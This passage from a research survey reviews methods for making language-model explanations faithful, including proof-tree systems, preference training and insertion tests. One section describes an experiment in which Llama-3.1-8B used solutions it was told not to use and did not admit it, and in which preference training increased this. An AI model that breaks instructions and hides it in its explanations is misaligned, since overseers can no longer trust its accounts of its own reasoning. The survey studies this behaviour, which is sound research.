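For each hypothesis, NELLIE first retrieves 15 facts and checks whether any of them supports it directly. If none does, a language model with 3 billion parameters proposes about 100 pairs of premises that might support it together. The collection would contain no support for many such pairs, so NELLIE guides the proposals. It either gives the model sentence patterns typical of WorldTree, such as "… is a kind of …", or fixes a retrieved fact as the first premise and has the model supply only the second.

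Several classifiers then discard pairs that don't support the hypothesis. Another filter uses a model to judge whether each premise is true and discards the pair if the model's confidence is below 0.5. NELLIE also uses a model's beliefs, then, but only to rule statements out. It then tries to prove each remaining premise, to a depth of five steps and for up to three minutes per answer option.

The score of a proof is the score of its weakest part:

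proof score = min(scores of all steps and of all matches with written facts).

Three parts that each score 0.9 give a proof score of 0.9 under this rule and 0.73 under Entailer's multiplication, so NELLIE does not penalise a proof for its length alone. The rule also saves time, because once NELLIE has a proof that scores 0.8, it can abandon any branch with a part below 0.8. Adding more parts cannot raise the minimum.

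Weir and colleagues compared the two systems on the questions behind EntailmentBank and on WorldTree's own test questions:

| System | Size of the language model | EntailmentBank questions | WorldTree questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELLIE | 3 billion | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Entailer, up to three levels | 3 billion | 48.7% | 45.2% |
| Entailer, one level | 3 billion | 64.9% | 47.7% |
| Entailer, up to three levels | 11 billion | 73.2% | 73.2% |

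NELLIE nearly matched a version of Entailer with a much larger language model, even though it had to find support for every branch. The smaller Entailer did worse with deeper proofs, perhaps because its own judgements were too unreliable to support further steps. The comparison favours NELLIE somewhat, because the explanations in both datasets come from the same facts that NELLIE searched.

Grounding proofs in written facts did not prevent bad reasoning. One proof concluded that planting a tree will have a negative effect on an ecosystem, because planting trees is a human activity and human activity can have a negative effect on an ecosystem. Both facts are acceptable, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since not every human activity has that effect. Weir and colleagues inspected 50 proof trees for correct answers and found 39 fully acceptable. Most of the others had a gap in one step.

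### What the winning tree leaves out

Tafjord and colleagues call Entailer's proofs faithful because the system always chooses the answer with the highest-scoring proof. This is true of the selection step, since the program compares proof scores and a different score could change the answer. The guarantee no longer holds when the system can also use direct scores. In a version that used whichever method gave higher confidence, the chosen answer did not have the best proof for 16.8% of OpenBookQA questions and 14.2% of QuaRTz questions.

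There is also evidence that the written facts matter for NELLIE. OpenBookQA questions often require everyday facts that WorldTree lacks, such as what a suit of armour is made of. When Weir and colleagues added a collection of such facts, without retraining, accuracy rose by 11 to 12 points. By contrast, when Raman and colleagues deleted almost the whole graph from the knowledge graph systems they tested, accuracy on OpenBookQA hardly changed. NELLIE cannot bypass its facts in this way, because it gives no answer if it finds no proof.

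Entailer's tree does not describe how the neural networks produced the scores. For one question, Entailer chose a mailing tube as something to make a telescope with. Its premises were that a telescope is made of a tube for observing and that a mailing tube is a kind of tube. The model may have scored this step highly because the premises support the conclusion, or because it already associated mailing tubes with telescopes and would have given any argument for that answer a high score. The tree would look the same in both cases. The separate judgements in Entailer's training data should make the second case less likely. A direct test would keep the conclusion, replace one premise with an irrelevant truth, and check whether the step's score falls.

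A related problem appears in Entailer's errors, where some premises nearly repeat the hypothesis. The model's direct score for such a premise is practically its direct score for the answer. The proof still determines which answer is selected, but the model has in effect answered without reasoning and attached a second sentence.

A tree also shows only why the chosen option scored well, although the choice depended on the other options too. In 136 wrong answers to EntailmentBank questions, NELLIE most often failed because it found no proof of the correct option. It then chose an incorrect option partly because the language model had not proposed the right premises for the correct one, or because time ran out. The tree for the chosen option doesn't show this. A more faithful explanation would include the best proofs of the rejected options and identify any for which the search found none.

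### Stricter checks and newer models

Both systems depend heavily on judging whether premises support a conclusion, and most of the premises that larger language models proposed still gave too little support. In *Enhancing Systematic Decompositional Natural Language Inference Using Informal Logic*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2024) rated about 1,000 steps proposed by ChatGPT and GPT-4. Only 27% gave sufficient support for their conclusion, and 49% contained at least one irrelevant premise. In one step, the conclusion was that erosion best explains how the Grand Canyon became so wide. The premises were that the canyon is a landscape, that its changes include becoming wider, and that erosion can change a landscape. These premises are all true, but they don't establish that erosion widened the canyon.

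They had GPT-4 apply their rating rules to thousands of further steps and trained smaller models to imitate its ratings. These models served as filters in TreeWise, a successor to NELLIE that uses ChatGPT to propose premises. On EntailmentBank questions, the new filters raised accuracy from 72.8% to 79.2% with WorldTree as the source and from 69.0% to 73.2% with Wikipedia. For comparison, ChatGPT reached 68.7% with WorldTree when it wrote whole trees at once and a scoring model picked the best. The quality score of TreeWise's trees also rose, from 71.6 to 75.2, but GPT-4 assigned these scores using the same rules it had used to label the filters' training data, so part of this gain may reflect a closer match to GPT-4's ratings rather than better trees.

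In *From Models to Microtheories*, Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024) used facts written by GPT-4 instead of by people. They asked it for general facts that would support the correct answers to 854 science training questions, and it produced about 20,000 sentences. When TreeWise could draw on these sentences as well as Wikipedia, the share of correct answers to new questions that it could fully prove rose from 84% to 92%, and its accuracy rose from 69.2% to 78%. A selection of 1,000 facts supported about as many correct answers as WorldTree, which is more than ten times larger.

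This saves a great deal of labour, but GPT-4 wrote three quarters of the facts in the resulting proofs, so a reader can no longer assume that a person wrote or checked the facts behind a "grounded" explanation. Because a version of ChatGPT, not GPT-4, searched for the proofs, the facts do not show the answering model's own knowledge, although the researchers describe the collection as a window into a model's knowledge.

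Searching backwards may not be the best method for newer models. *LogicTree* (2025) compares it with forward search, which starts from the facts and draws conclusions until it reaches the hypothesis. On logic puzzles, the backward system LAMBADA produced fewer correct proofs than the forward methods and needed more steps. Language models were also more accurate at drawing a conclusion from given facts than at working backwards from one. TreeWise combines the two approaches by drawing some conclusions from retrieved documents before it looks for premises.

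Formal provers can take over judging individual steps. In *Verification and Refinement of Natural Language Explanations through LLM-Symbolic Theorem Proving* (2024), a language model translates a premise, an explanation and a hypothesis into logical formulas. Isabelle, a program that checks proofs mechanically, then tests whether the hypothesis follows. If it doesn't, a language model revises the explanation. This gives a much firmer guarantee of validity than a neural score, if the translation is correct. But the hypothesis is fixed from the start, so the procedure repairs a post-hoc explanation. The revised version may be a better argument without describing the model's original reasoning any more accurately.

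In *Knowing When the Evidence Is Enough* (October 2026), Zhang and Sun describe CERTIFY, a system that uses logic to decide whether it has enough evidence to answer a question. A language model first breaks the question into the facts it requires. For example, CERTIFY needs both release dates to say which of two films came out first. It searches for each fact separately, and a language model judges whether a passage states it. CERTIFY also checks that the passage is about the right film and not one with a similar name.

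A simple logical procedure then makes the decision. It starts with the set X of facts found and applies every rule whose requirements are all in X:

X ← X ∪ {c : some rule says "A implies c", and every fact in A is in X}.

CERTIFY repeats this until nothing new appears. If the answer is in the final set, it drops every passage the derivation doesn't need and then answers. Otherwise, it declines and names what is missing. With only one release date, for example, the rule for comparing the films never applies, however many passages mention both titles.

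A language model's answers were correct 80.0% of the time when it read only the remaining passages, compared with 56.7% when it read everything the search had retrieved. Zhang and Sun also created unanswerable questions by deleting a needed fact from the collection. When the deleted fact could be traced to a requirement, CERTIFY identified the correct requirement 87.6% of the time.

The derivation faithfully explains why CERTIFY answered or declined, because the logical procedure, which involves no neural network, made that decision. It explains less about the answer itself. A language model still reads the dates from the passages and works out which is earlier, and it may also have learned about the films in training. The derivation guarantees that the system had accepted a passage for each date, but not that the model compared the dates.

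## Training and prompting models to explain themselves

The most direct way to explain a step that a language model performs, such as CERTIFY's comparison of two dates, is to have the model explain its own answers. Mayne and colleagues found that such self-explanations already help predict a model's answers to related questions. To improve them, developers can train a model to write what a person would write or to describe what the model does. These targets conflict for the model that reacts only to "empty-handed" in the stick example, because an explanation that matches its behaviour would not mention the stick.

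### Imitating human explanations

Developers often train a single network on e-SNLI to write the label and then the explanation. If y₁, …, yₙ are the correct label and the words of the human explanation for an input *x*, the loss is

L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, x).

If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.90 and each of the 11 words in the annotator's explanation a probability of 0.50, the label adds 0.11 to the loss and the explanation adds 7.6. Training therefore mostly pushes the network to reproduce the annotator's wording, and neither term depends on how the network reached the label.

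Yuan, Sun and colleagues trained T5 and BART, a similar network, in this way as a baseline for their own method in *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (2024), then applied the insertion test of Atanasova and colleagues. In e-SNLI examples where an inserted adjective could change the label, T5's explanation left out such an adjective in 47.7% of cases and BART's in 57.7%. On ComVE, both figures were above 91%. These results show that imitating human explanations does not ensure faithfulness, but they don't show that it reduces faithfulness, because the comparison includes no model that learned to explain itself without human text.

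### Training on human preferences

Chat models usually go through a further stage of training. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer, and developers train the language model to produce responses that score highly. In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argue that this stage in effect optimises for plausibility and could work against faithfulness. They reason that models already sound human because they learned from human text, and that raters then reward explanations that seem coherent to them.

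Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation cites blood counts and hormone levels, but the prediction depends on the weekday of the appointment. A doctor who finds the explanation medically sensible may not look further. They accept that readers sometimes need plausibility. For example, a student who asks for the value of 5! is better served by 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 than by learning that the model had memorised 120. They present these points as a position and report no experiments.

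Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, who also ran the independent checks on explanation regularisation, tested part of the argument in *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025). They gave Llama-3.1-8B algebra problems and a "math book" that contained the solutions, and told it not to use them. In another task, they asked the model to choose a male or female pronoun for a sentence that mentioned a profession, and told it not to rely on stereotypes. The model wrote its reasoning before each answer.

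To detect use of the forbidden clue, the researchers replaced the solution with an unrelated one, or the profession with a neutral word such as "person". They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the model gave the correct or stereotypical answer only when the clue was present, but did not acknowledge using the clue. For training, they sampled ten responses per question and ranked them with a ready-made reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) then made the top-ranked response more likely and the bottom-ranked one less likely. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful explanations, for the model's single most likely response and for a majority vote over 16 responses.

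| Training | Algebra: single | Algebra: majority | Pronouns: single | Pronouns: majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.8 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 14.1 |
| DPO, smaller reward model | 25.7 | 34.0 | 13.2 | 9.8 |
| The same, with disclosure | 22.8 | 31.6 | 7.4 | 3.9 |
| DPO, larger reward model | 27.2 | 33.9 | 20.8 | 25.0 |
| The same, with disclosure | 23.6 | 32.5 | 12.3 | 11.7 |

Ordinary DPO raised the percentage in six of eight comparisons and lowered it in two. A reward model receives only the prompt and the response, so it can penalise a response that admits to using the math book but cannot detect unmentioned use. To address this, in the "disclosure" rows, the researchers checked whether the model still gave the correct or stereotypical answer without the clue. If it didn't, they added a sentence to the response saying that the model had used the clue, and then had the response scored.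 The percentage was lower than with ordinary DPO in all eight comparisons.

The experiment supports the claim that preference training can make explanations less faithful, at least where an honest explanation would reveal that the model broke an instruction. Ferreira and colleagues did not measure plausibility, test whether raters' liking for coherent explanations has the same effect in ordinary conversation, or test the claim about learning from human text. However, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, cite work by McMillan and colleagues in which training on human feedback improved faithfulness in particular settings.

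### Explanations as extra training material

Developers may also attach explanations to training labels just to make a model more accurate. Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Regularization Through Reasoning* by training Mistral-7B to rate conversations for naturalness, comprehensiveness and staying on topic. Three language models supplied the ratings and explanations, so the experiment did not test human-written text.

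Models that learned ratings and explanations together predicted the ratings better than models that learned ratings alone in all 18 combinations of dataset and quality. The researchers also tested the naturalness models on datasets they had not trained on, and explanations lowered the error in 45 of 49 comparisons overall. On 500 conversations rated by human experts, a model trained on a mixture of datasets had a mean squared error of 0.0117 with explanations and 0.0175 without.

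The researchers then replaced the explanations with random words. Words from a dictionary brought little benefit, and on several datasets the model did no better than one trained on ratings alone. Words from the whole collection of explanations helped consistently. Drawing them only from explanations for the same rating helped slightly more, and the original explanations worked best.

Part of the gain therefore doesn't require meaningful explanations. Words drawn from the whole collection contain no information about the specific conversation, so they probably help by reducing overfitting, as Shah and colleagues suggest. The rest of the gain depends on what the explanations mean, or at least on words that fit the rating.

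Shah and colleagues also found that models trained with explanations were less certain of their output in the later layers and usually slightly more certain in the last layer. They interpret this as more thorough deliberation, but uncertainty in these layers is weak evidence for that. Their accuracy results all concern the ratings, so they don't show whether the explanations describe how the models chose those ratings.

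### Human explanations in prompts

A model can also learn from explanations without training if its prompt includes a few solved examples with explanations. In August 2026, Dhaini and colleagues compared explanations written by people, the tested model itself and another language model, using four models and six benchmarks. Their examples were questions that the tested model had previously answered wrongly. Human explanations were available for e-SNLI and ECQA.

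On classification tasks, explanations written by another language model often brought the largest gains and were competitive with human ones where both existed. On mathematics, the effect depended more on the model and on who wrote the explanations. Swapping explanations between examples removed only part of the benefit, which again suggests that their content matters but does not explain all of the gain.

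The study scored only the self-explanations for faithfulness, so it doesn't show whether human explanations are more faithful. That question hardly applies to explanations that annotators wrote without any model. The tested model had answered these questions wrongly, and the researchers had it write new explanations for the correct answers. Prompts that used its explanations of its original wrong answers were less helpful on average. An explanation can therefore help a model answer new questions without describing how it answered an earlier one. Choosing the self-explanations with the highest faithfulness scores improved accuracy only slightly on average, and sometimes reduced it.

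### Showing the generator which words mattered

G-Tex, the method that Yuan and colleagues compared with ordinary training, keeps human explanations as the target but gives the generator information about the model's behaviour:

1. A base model learns to predict labels only.
2. The attention weights of one influential head in its last layer identify the important words, pairs of words or phrases in each input.
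3. Software links these words in a graph.
4. A new network receives the graph through an extra layer, placed three quarters of the way up the part that reads the input. It learns to write both the label and the human explanation.

The table shows results for graphs of single words, before and after adding G-Tex. "Omission" counts examples where the explanation doesn't mention a decisive word, as a percentage of the examples whose label an insertion could change. "Overall" is the same count as a percentage of all examples. SacreBLEU measures how many word sequences an explanation shares with the human-written one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

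| Model and dataset | Omission | Overall | SacreBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, e-SNLI | 47.7 → 33.8 | 17.7 → 11.1 | 15.4 → 16.4 |
| BART, e-SNLI | 57.7 → 44.7 | 22.5 → 14.8 | 15.7 → 16.3 |
| T5, ComVE | 92.4 → 90.5 | 69.0 → 57.5 | 7.6 → 9.0 |
| BART, ComVE | 91.1 → 87.9 | 70.5 → 58.3 | 10.1 → 10.6 |

The paper's headline improvement of up to 12.18% is in percentage points and comes from BART on ComVE. Most of it does not reflect better explanations, because the overall rate also falls when insertions change fewer labels. The figures imply that the share of examples with a changeable label fell from about 77% to 66%, which alone would have lowered the overall rate by about 10 points. On e-SNLI, omissions fell by 13 to 14 points, which is much better evidence that the explanations improved.

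The choice of highlights also mattered. When Yuan and colleagues gave T5 pairs of words or phrases on ComVE, the overall rate rose from 69.0% to more than 76%.

G-Tex trains on human text and attention weights, while the test inserts new words, so the test differs from the training signal. But the highlighted words come from the base model, and the new network predicts its own label. If the two networks reach their predictions differently, G-Tex guides the new network's explanation with words that were important to the base model.

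The explanations became both more faithful and more like human ones, so the two goals need not conflict. This is unsurprising for e-SNLI, where annotators had to reuse important words from the sentences. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that larger models' self-explanations are more faithful and closer to human highlights.

### Revising explanations after the answer

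*Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Wang and Atanasova, 2025) uses prompts alone to have a model revise its explanations. The model answers a question and explains its answer. It then receives feedback and rewrites the explanation, up to three times. The feedback is either the model's own written critique or a list of the five most important input words. Wang and Atanasova get the list by asking the model to score the words or by calculating scores from attention or integrated gradients.

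They tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of ComVE, ECQA and e-SNLI, with 20 insertions per question. These are the average percentages of explanations that left out a word that had changed the answer:

| Method | Unfaithful |
|---|---|
| First explanation | 54.8 |
| Most representative of 20 explanations | 49.7 |
| Written critique | 47.6 |
| Five words chosen by the model | 37.2 |
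| Five words chosen by integrated gradients | 36.3 |
| Five words chosen by attention | 36.0 |

Wang and Atanasova conclude that models can refine their explanations to better reflect their actual reasoning. The gains could also come from mentioning more words, since the insertion test doesn't penalise unnecessary mentions. A model given five words from a short sentence pair is likely to mention an inserted word, and the explanations also grew longer with each round. Length alone can't explain the differences between methods, though, because the written critiques added the most length but produced the smallest gain. Comparing the five-word lists with random ones, or using the correlational test of Siegel and colleagues, would show how much of the gain comes from identifying the right words.

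The feedback and the test are closely related because both depend on which input words influenced the answer. The answer is fixed before the first explanation, so the procedure can improve only the explanation. The researchers did not measure agreement with human explanations.

### Rewarding explanations that support the answer

Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, begin with a weakness of explanations for fake-review detection. GPT-4 cited a review's very positive language both as a reason to call it truthful and as a reason to call it deceptive. An explanation that fits either answer can't tell us why the model chose one of them. The researchers therefore measure how far an explanation *e* moves the model towards its answer *a* and away from the alternative ¬*a*, given the question *q*:

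C(e) = log [P(a | q, e) / P(¬a | q, e)] − log [P(a | q) / P(¬a | q)].

If a model gives "truthful" a probability of 0.80 from the review alone and 0.95 from the review and explanation together, the score is ln(0.95/0.05) − ln(0.80/0.20), or about 1.56. If the explanation instead lowers the probability to 0.60, the score is about −0.98.

The researchers first trained versions of Mistral, Llama-2 and Yi-1.5 to classify hotel and product reviews, which the models initially did poorly. After this training, between 62% and 86% of the models' explanations had negative scores. For each training review, the researchers then sampled 80 explanations of the model's answer and used DPO to favour the highest-scoring ones over the lowest-scoring. Average scores rose for every model on both datasets, by 1.8 to 6.6, but three of the six averages remained below zero.

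For the faithfulness test, a student model learned from 10 or 20 reviews with the original model's answers and explanations. It then predicted the original model's answers to new reviews without seeing explanations. The student's F1 was 1.5 to 9.7 points higher with explanations from the DPO-trained model than with ordinary ones. For Yi-1.5 on product reviews, the student's F1 was 67.8 with no explanations in training, 75.5 with ordinary ones and 85.2 with those from the DPO-trained model.

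This test is quite different from the training signal, which makes the result more convincing. However, the original models classified reviews well, with F1 scores of 93% to 94%, so an explanation that teaches the student to recognise fake reviews will help it match their answers, even if the explanation doesn't describe how they worked. A control like the one Mayne and colleagues used, with explanations from a different model that gave the same answers, would address this.

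The score measures how persuasive an explanation is to the model. A point that had no effect on the model's classification of the review could still make the explanation persuasive afterwards. Consistency is therefore at most a necessary condition for faithfulness, as the paper's title indicates. Zhao and Daumé compared the explanations with one another, not with human-written ones.

### Training on the model's most influential word

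Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, derive the training target from the model's behaviour. They hide each input word in turn and find the one whose absence most lowers the probability of the model's answer. In "I hate waking up early", that word might be "hate". They then train the model to give explanations based on that word in one of three styles: naming it, rewriting the sentence with it blacked out, or replacing it so that the answer changes.

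Researchers trained Tulu-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on sentiment, natural language inference and news topics. An explanation passes if making the corresponding edit to the input changes the model's answer. The pass rate rose after training in 15 of 18 comparisons. On sentiment, when the 7-billion-parameter model explained its answer by naming a word, the rate rose from 12.0% to 30.0%. That is still low, but hiding a single word often cannot change an answer. In a sample, hiding even the words chosen as training targets changed the answer only about 34% of the time.

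This test is nearly the same as the training signal, so transfer to other explanation styles is more informative. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) had proposed training a model on one kind of explanation and testing it on another. On sentiment, models that had learned to name the influential word also became better at blacking out and replacing words. Naming also transferred to other tasks, with the larger model gaining 7.2 points on natural language inference and 4.4 on news, but the other two styles transferred poorly between tasks.

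The training also changed the models' answers. After the models learned to name influential words in news items, accuracy on news topics fell from 75.0% to 53.2% for the smaller model and from 81.5% to 59.7% for the larger one. Doi and colleagues do not regard these changes as significant, but drops this large mean that the trained models no longer make the same decisions. A higher flip rate could then partly reflect less stable answers. The researchers did not compare the explanations with human ones or test whether people find them useful.

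### Rewarding disclosure directly

In July 2026, Cheah and colleagues turned the insertion test into a reward for reinforcement learning. In one of their examples, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and a model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If inserting "secretly" changes the answer to taking credit, the explanation should mention "secretly". If the answer stays the same, the explanation should leave the word out. The reward is

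r = 1 if the explanation mentions the insertion and the answer changed, or if neither is the case; otherwise r = 0.

The researchers used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with questions from e-SNLI and a dataset about social situations. They inserted hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", as well as random words. They made sure half of the insertions changed the answer, so a model that mentioned all of them, or none, would earn an average reward of 0.5. For each question, the model wrote 16 explanations, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely.

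The evaluation measured the correlation between whether a model mentioned an insertion and whether the insertion influenced it. This correlation was close to zero before training. For example, a model that mentioned 40 of 50 influential words and 10 of 50 others would have an average reward of 0.80 and a correlation of 0.60. After training, the correlation reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen in the test with random words, and 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen in the test with hints.

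The training reward is almost the same as the evaluation measure, so the results on unfamiliar material matter most. The training carried over to two datasets the models had not trained on, with correlations of up to 0.691. Transfer between kinds of insertion was weak. After training on random words, Llama scored 0.178 on hints, but training on hints did not help with random words, and Qwen showed no transfer in either direction. The models seem to have learned mainly to report the kind of influence they were trained on.

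In a separate experiment, supervised training taught the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. On random words, the correlation between their replies and the truth rose to 0.537 for Llama and 0.552 for Qwen. Yet their written explanations still failed to mention the influential words. Being able to detect an influence was not enough for the models to disclose it unprompted. (The paper reports identical scores on hints for the supervised and reinforcement-trained models, so only the results on random words allow a comparison.)

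The explanations did not overlap more with the question when they correctly mentioned an insertion, so copying the question probably does not explain why they mentioned more insertions. They did become shorter, especially when they left the insertion out, so readers may get less context. Cheah and colleagues did not measure plausibility or people's preferences, so it is unknown whether these explanations became more or less like human ones.

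The reward also applies only to the explanation, but the same weights produce the answers. Before training, the researchers recorded which insertions changed the model's answer, and they did not update these records during training. The correlation could therefore have risen partly because the answers drifted towards the old records, rather than only because the explanations became more accurate. The researchers did not measure this drift or its effect on accuracy, and they propose recomputing each insertion's influence throughout training.

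## Whether explanations that agree with people are more faithful

Many studies of self-explanations measure either faithfulness or agreement with people, but not both. When researchers measure both on the same models, the two sometimes rise together. Agreement may make explanations more faithful, or something else may raise both.

### Why larger models score higher on both

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, from September 2026, covers ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model labelled a film review or a pair of sentences from e-SNLI, explained its answer by making a small edit intended to reverse the label, and then labelled the edited text. For example, a model that had called a review negative might replace "dull" with "engaging".

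The flip rate here is the share of edits that reversed the model's own label. Agreement is the share of changes that fell inside human highlights, so a model that changed five words, three of them highlighted, would score 60%. The table compares the smallest and largest model in each family, averaged over three prompt wordings.

| Task and family | Flip rate: smallest → largest | Agreement: smallest → largest |
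|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, Llama 3 | 4.2% → 89.3% | 33.4% → 50.0% |
| Film reviews, Qwen 2.5 | 12.4% → 87.3% | 29.8% → 58.5% |
| e-SNLI, Llama 3 | 19.8% → 88.5% | 25.7% → 50.5% |
| e-SNLI, Qwen 2.5 | 51.4% → 93.6% | 34.1% → 49.8% |

The paper's headline correlation of 0.87 is between model size and flip rate. Size and agreement have a correlation of 0.78. The researchers conclude that faithful self-explanations are also more human-aligned, but they did not correlate flip rate with agreement directly. If two quantities have correlations r₁ and r₂ with a third, their own correlation must lie within

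r₁r₂ ± √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)),

which is between 0.36 and 0.99 here. Flip rate and agreement must therefore rise together to some extent across all the results. At the lower end of this range, however, they would be perfectly negatively related once we take size into account.

The models' general ability could explain the trend. A capable model tends to label the review correctly, know which words readers treat as evidence, follow the instruction to edit them, and recognise that the edited review is now positive. These skills raise both scores, but none requires the model to know how it reached its first answer. Replacing every negative word in a short review should reverse the label of almost any competent classifier, whichever of those words it relied on. The researchers could have checked this by testing each model on edits written by another model, much as Mayne and colleagues did with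 explanations. They controlled for the dataset, model family and prompt, but not for ability, and they describe their analysis as descriptive, not causal.

In the study, the flip rate sometimes rose from one model size to the next while agreement with people fell. With the basic prompt, the flip rate on film reviews rose from 21.6% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 64.8% for the 7-billion-parameter one, while agreement fell slightly, from 34.5% to 33.1%. Between the 3-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the flip rate rose from 43.7% to 79.9% and agreement fell from 40.3% to 35.9%.

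The prompts provide a better test because they can change agreement while the model stays the same. In one version, the model first listed the words behind its label and then edited only words from that list. Compared with the basic prompt, this raised agreement in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, and average agreement rose from 40.1% to 46.5%. The flip rate rose in 11 combinations and fell in nine, and its average went from 61.8% to 62.9%. For the three largest Qwen models, agreement rose and the flip rate fell on both tasks. Restricting edits to the listed words may have prevented some flips, but the explanations became more human-like without becoming consistently more faithful by this measure.

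Edits that change more than necessary can also produce high flip rates. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) found that models readily produce edits that reverse their answers, but that these edits are trivial and reveal little about where the model's answer would change. Heavier rewriting is unlikely to explain the 2026 results, since larger models' edits stayed slightly closer to the original text.

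The advantage of size may not continue among the most capable models. Mayne and colleagues found that larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave self-explanations that were steadily more useful for predicting their answers, with a similar trend in Gemma 3. They found no clear trend among proprietary models and suggest that size matters less beyond a modest level of capability. Models that give plausible explanations also do not always give faithful ones. In *LExT* (2025), which covers medical questions, the specialised model BioMistral scored highly on plausibility but poorly on faithfulness, while Llama and Gemma scored well on both.

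### Comparing explanations of the same model

Differences in ability matter less when researchers compare several explanations of one model. In *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked models to list the most important words in an input and compared these self-explanations with three attribution methods. The list had as many words as people had highlighted in the input. They measured agreement by the overlap between the listed and highlighted words (F1), and faithfulness by how often the model's prediction changed when they masked the listed words (the flip rate).

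The study used e-SNLI, the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and MedicalBios, where a model infers a medical worker's occupation from a short biography. It also trained three open models on the correct labels, without showing them any highlights. The results below are from after that training. Saliency scores each word by the size of its gradient.

| Words chosen by | Mistral, e-SNLI: agreement | Flip rate | Llama 3, MedicalBios: agreement | Flip rate |
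|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-explanation | 35.3 | 16.3 | 59.8 | 16.1 |
| Attention | 42.1 | 43.7 | 29.6 | 10.7 |
| Saliency | 49.7 | 50.0 | 41.7 | 15.2 |
| Input × gradient | 42.7 | 41.3 | 46.7 | 18.8 |
| Random choice | 26.5 | 27.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 |
| Human annotators | – | 50.0 | – | 22.3 |
| All words masked | – | 68.7 | – | 73.2 |

For Mistral on e-SNLI, saliency did better than self-explanations on both measures. For Llama 3 on MedicalBios, self-explanations scored 13 points higher than input × gradient for agreement with people, but masking their words changed slightly fewer labels (16.1% compared with 18.8%). MedicalBios has only about 100 biographies, so that difference is just three predictions, too few to conclude that the self-explanations were less faithful. Still, their higher agreement brought no visible advantage in faithfulness. The results for Llama 2 were similar. Its self-explanations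 scored 50.5 for agreement and 14.2% for flip rate, compared with 35.4 and 16.8% for input × gradient.

Fayyaz and colleagues reported in the abstract of their paper's first version that self-explanations agreed more with people than attributions did. In the revised version, they instead report that attributions agree more in most cases, especially after training. The MedicalBios results are an exception, so neither kind of explanation always agrees more with people.

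The low flip rate for Mistral's self-explanations may reflect a problem with the word lists themselves, since masking the listed words changed fewer labels than masking random ones. Fayyaz and colleagues note that models sometimes list the wrong number of words or include words that are not in the input. If Mistral listed fewer usable words than requested, masking them would have less effect. The agreement and flip-rate scores also don't always describe the same explanation. For agreement, the researchers asked the model to explain the correct label, because annotators had explained that label, but for the flip rate they asked it to explain its own prediction.

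Their training experiment shows that better task performance can raise both scores. Training Llama 2 on e-SNLI labels alone raised its saliency scores' agreement with human highlights from 34.9 to 46.6 and the flip rate from 1.7% to 46.7%. The researchers had not trained the model to agree with those highlights, but someone who compared only these two versions might conclude that greater agreement had made the explanations more faithful.

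The same kind of training had a different effect on MedicalBios, where the models were already accurate. The agreement of Mistral's saliency scores rose from 40.8 to 46.9, but the flip rate fell from 30.3% to 15.9%. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to use more clues in each biography, so it could still find the right label when a few were missing. If so, the flip rate fell because the classifier became more robust rather than because its explanations got worse.

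### When masking changes almost nothing

The 1.7% for Llama 2 on e-SNLI is weak evidence about its explanations, because before training the model labelled more than 80% of the examples "entailment". Mistral was right only 31% of the time on this three-label task, and masking every word in the input changed none of its predictions.

The most faithful explanation of a model that nearly always gives the same answer would be that it does so, but no list of input words can express this. Flip rates are then meaningless for comparing methods and misleading for comparing models. Weak models tend to have both low flip rates and explanations that agree poorly with people, so pooling them with stronger models can create a correlation between faithfulness and agreement. The smallest Llama model in the 2026 study reversed only 3% of its own labels on film reviews with the basic prompt. This may be an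 example of the problem, although the model may also have written poor edits.

A milder bias can also limit the flip rate. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024), Gemma-2B classified food recall notices by hazard. It always answered "biological" when the whole notice was masked. It had already given that answer for about 30% of the notices, so masking everything could change at most about 70% of its predictions.

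Fayyaz and colleagues dealt with the problem by training the models first, which made their predictions more varied. The flip rates then became more informative, but only about the trained models.

### Why masking human highlights works so well

Fayyaz and colleagues tested nine combinations of model and dataset. In eight of them, after training, masking the human highlights changed at least as many of the model's labels as masking the best model-based explanation. The annotators had never seen the models, but the models may have learned to rely on much the same evidence as people, which would make the human highlights reasonably faithful.

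But masking may also change the right answer. One e-SNLI example has a premise about five children playing football and a hypothesis about ten children playing. People highlighted "five" and "ten". Without those words, nothing in the text supports "contradiction", so an accurate model should change its answer, whether it originally compared the numbers or used a shortcut that the masking also disrupted. The flip rate therefore partly measures whether an explanation names the evidence a person would name, so some association between agreement and flip rate follows from how researchers measure them.

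Randl and colleagues came to a similar conclusion after testing three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters on food recalls and film reviews. On average, self-explanations matched human highlights better than attributions did, but on the food recalls the researchers saw no clear connection between how well a method matched human highlights and how faithful it was. Masking the words people had highlighted was also an effective way to change the models' answers. The researchers argue that self-explanations pass this kind of masking test because they imitate human judgement, not because models have insight into their own processing.

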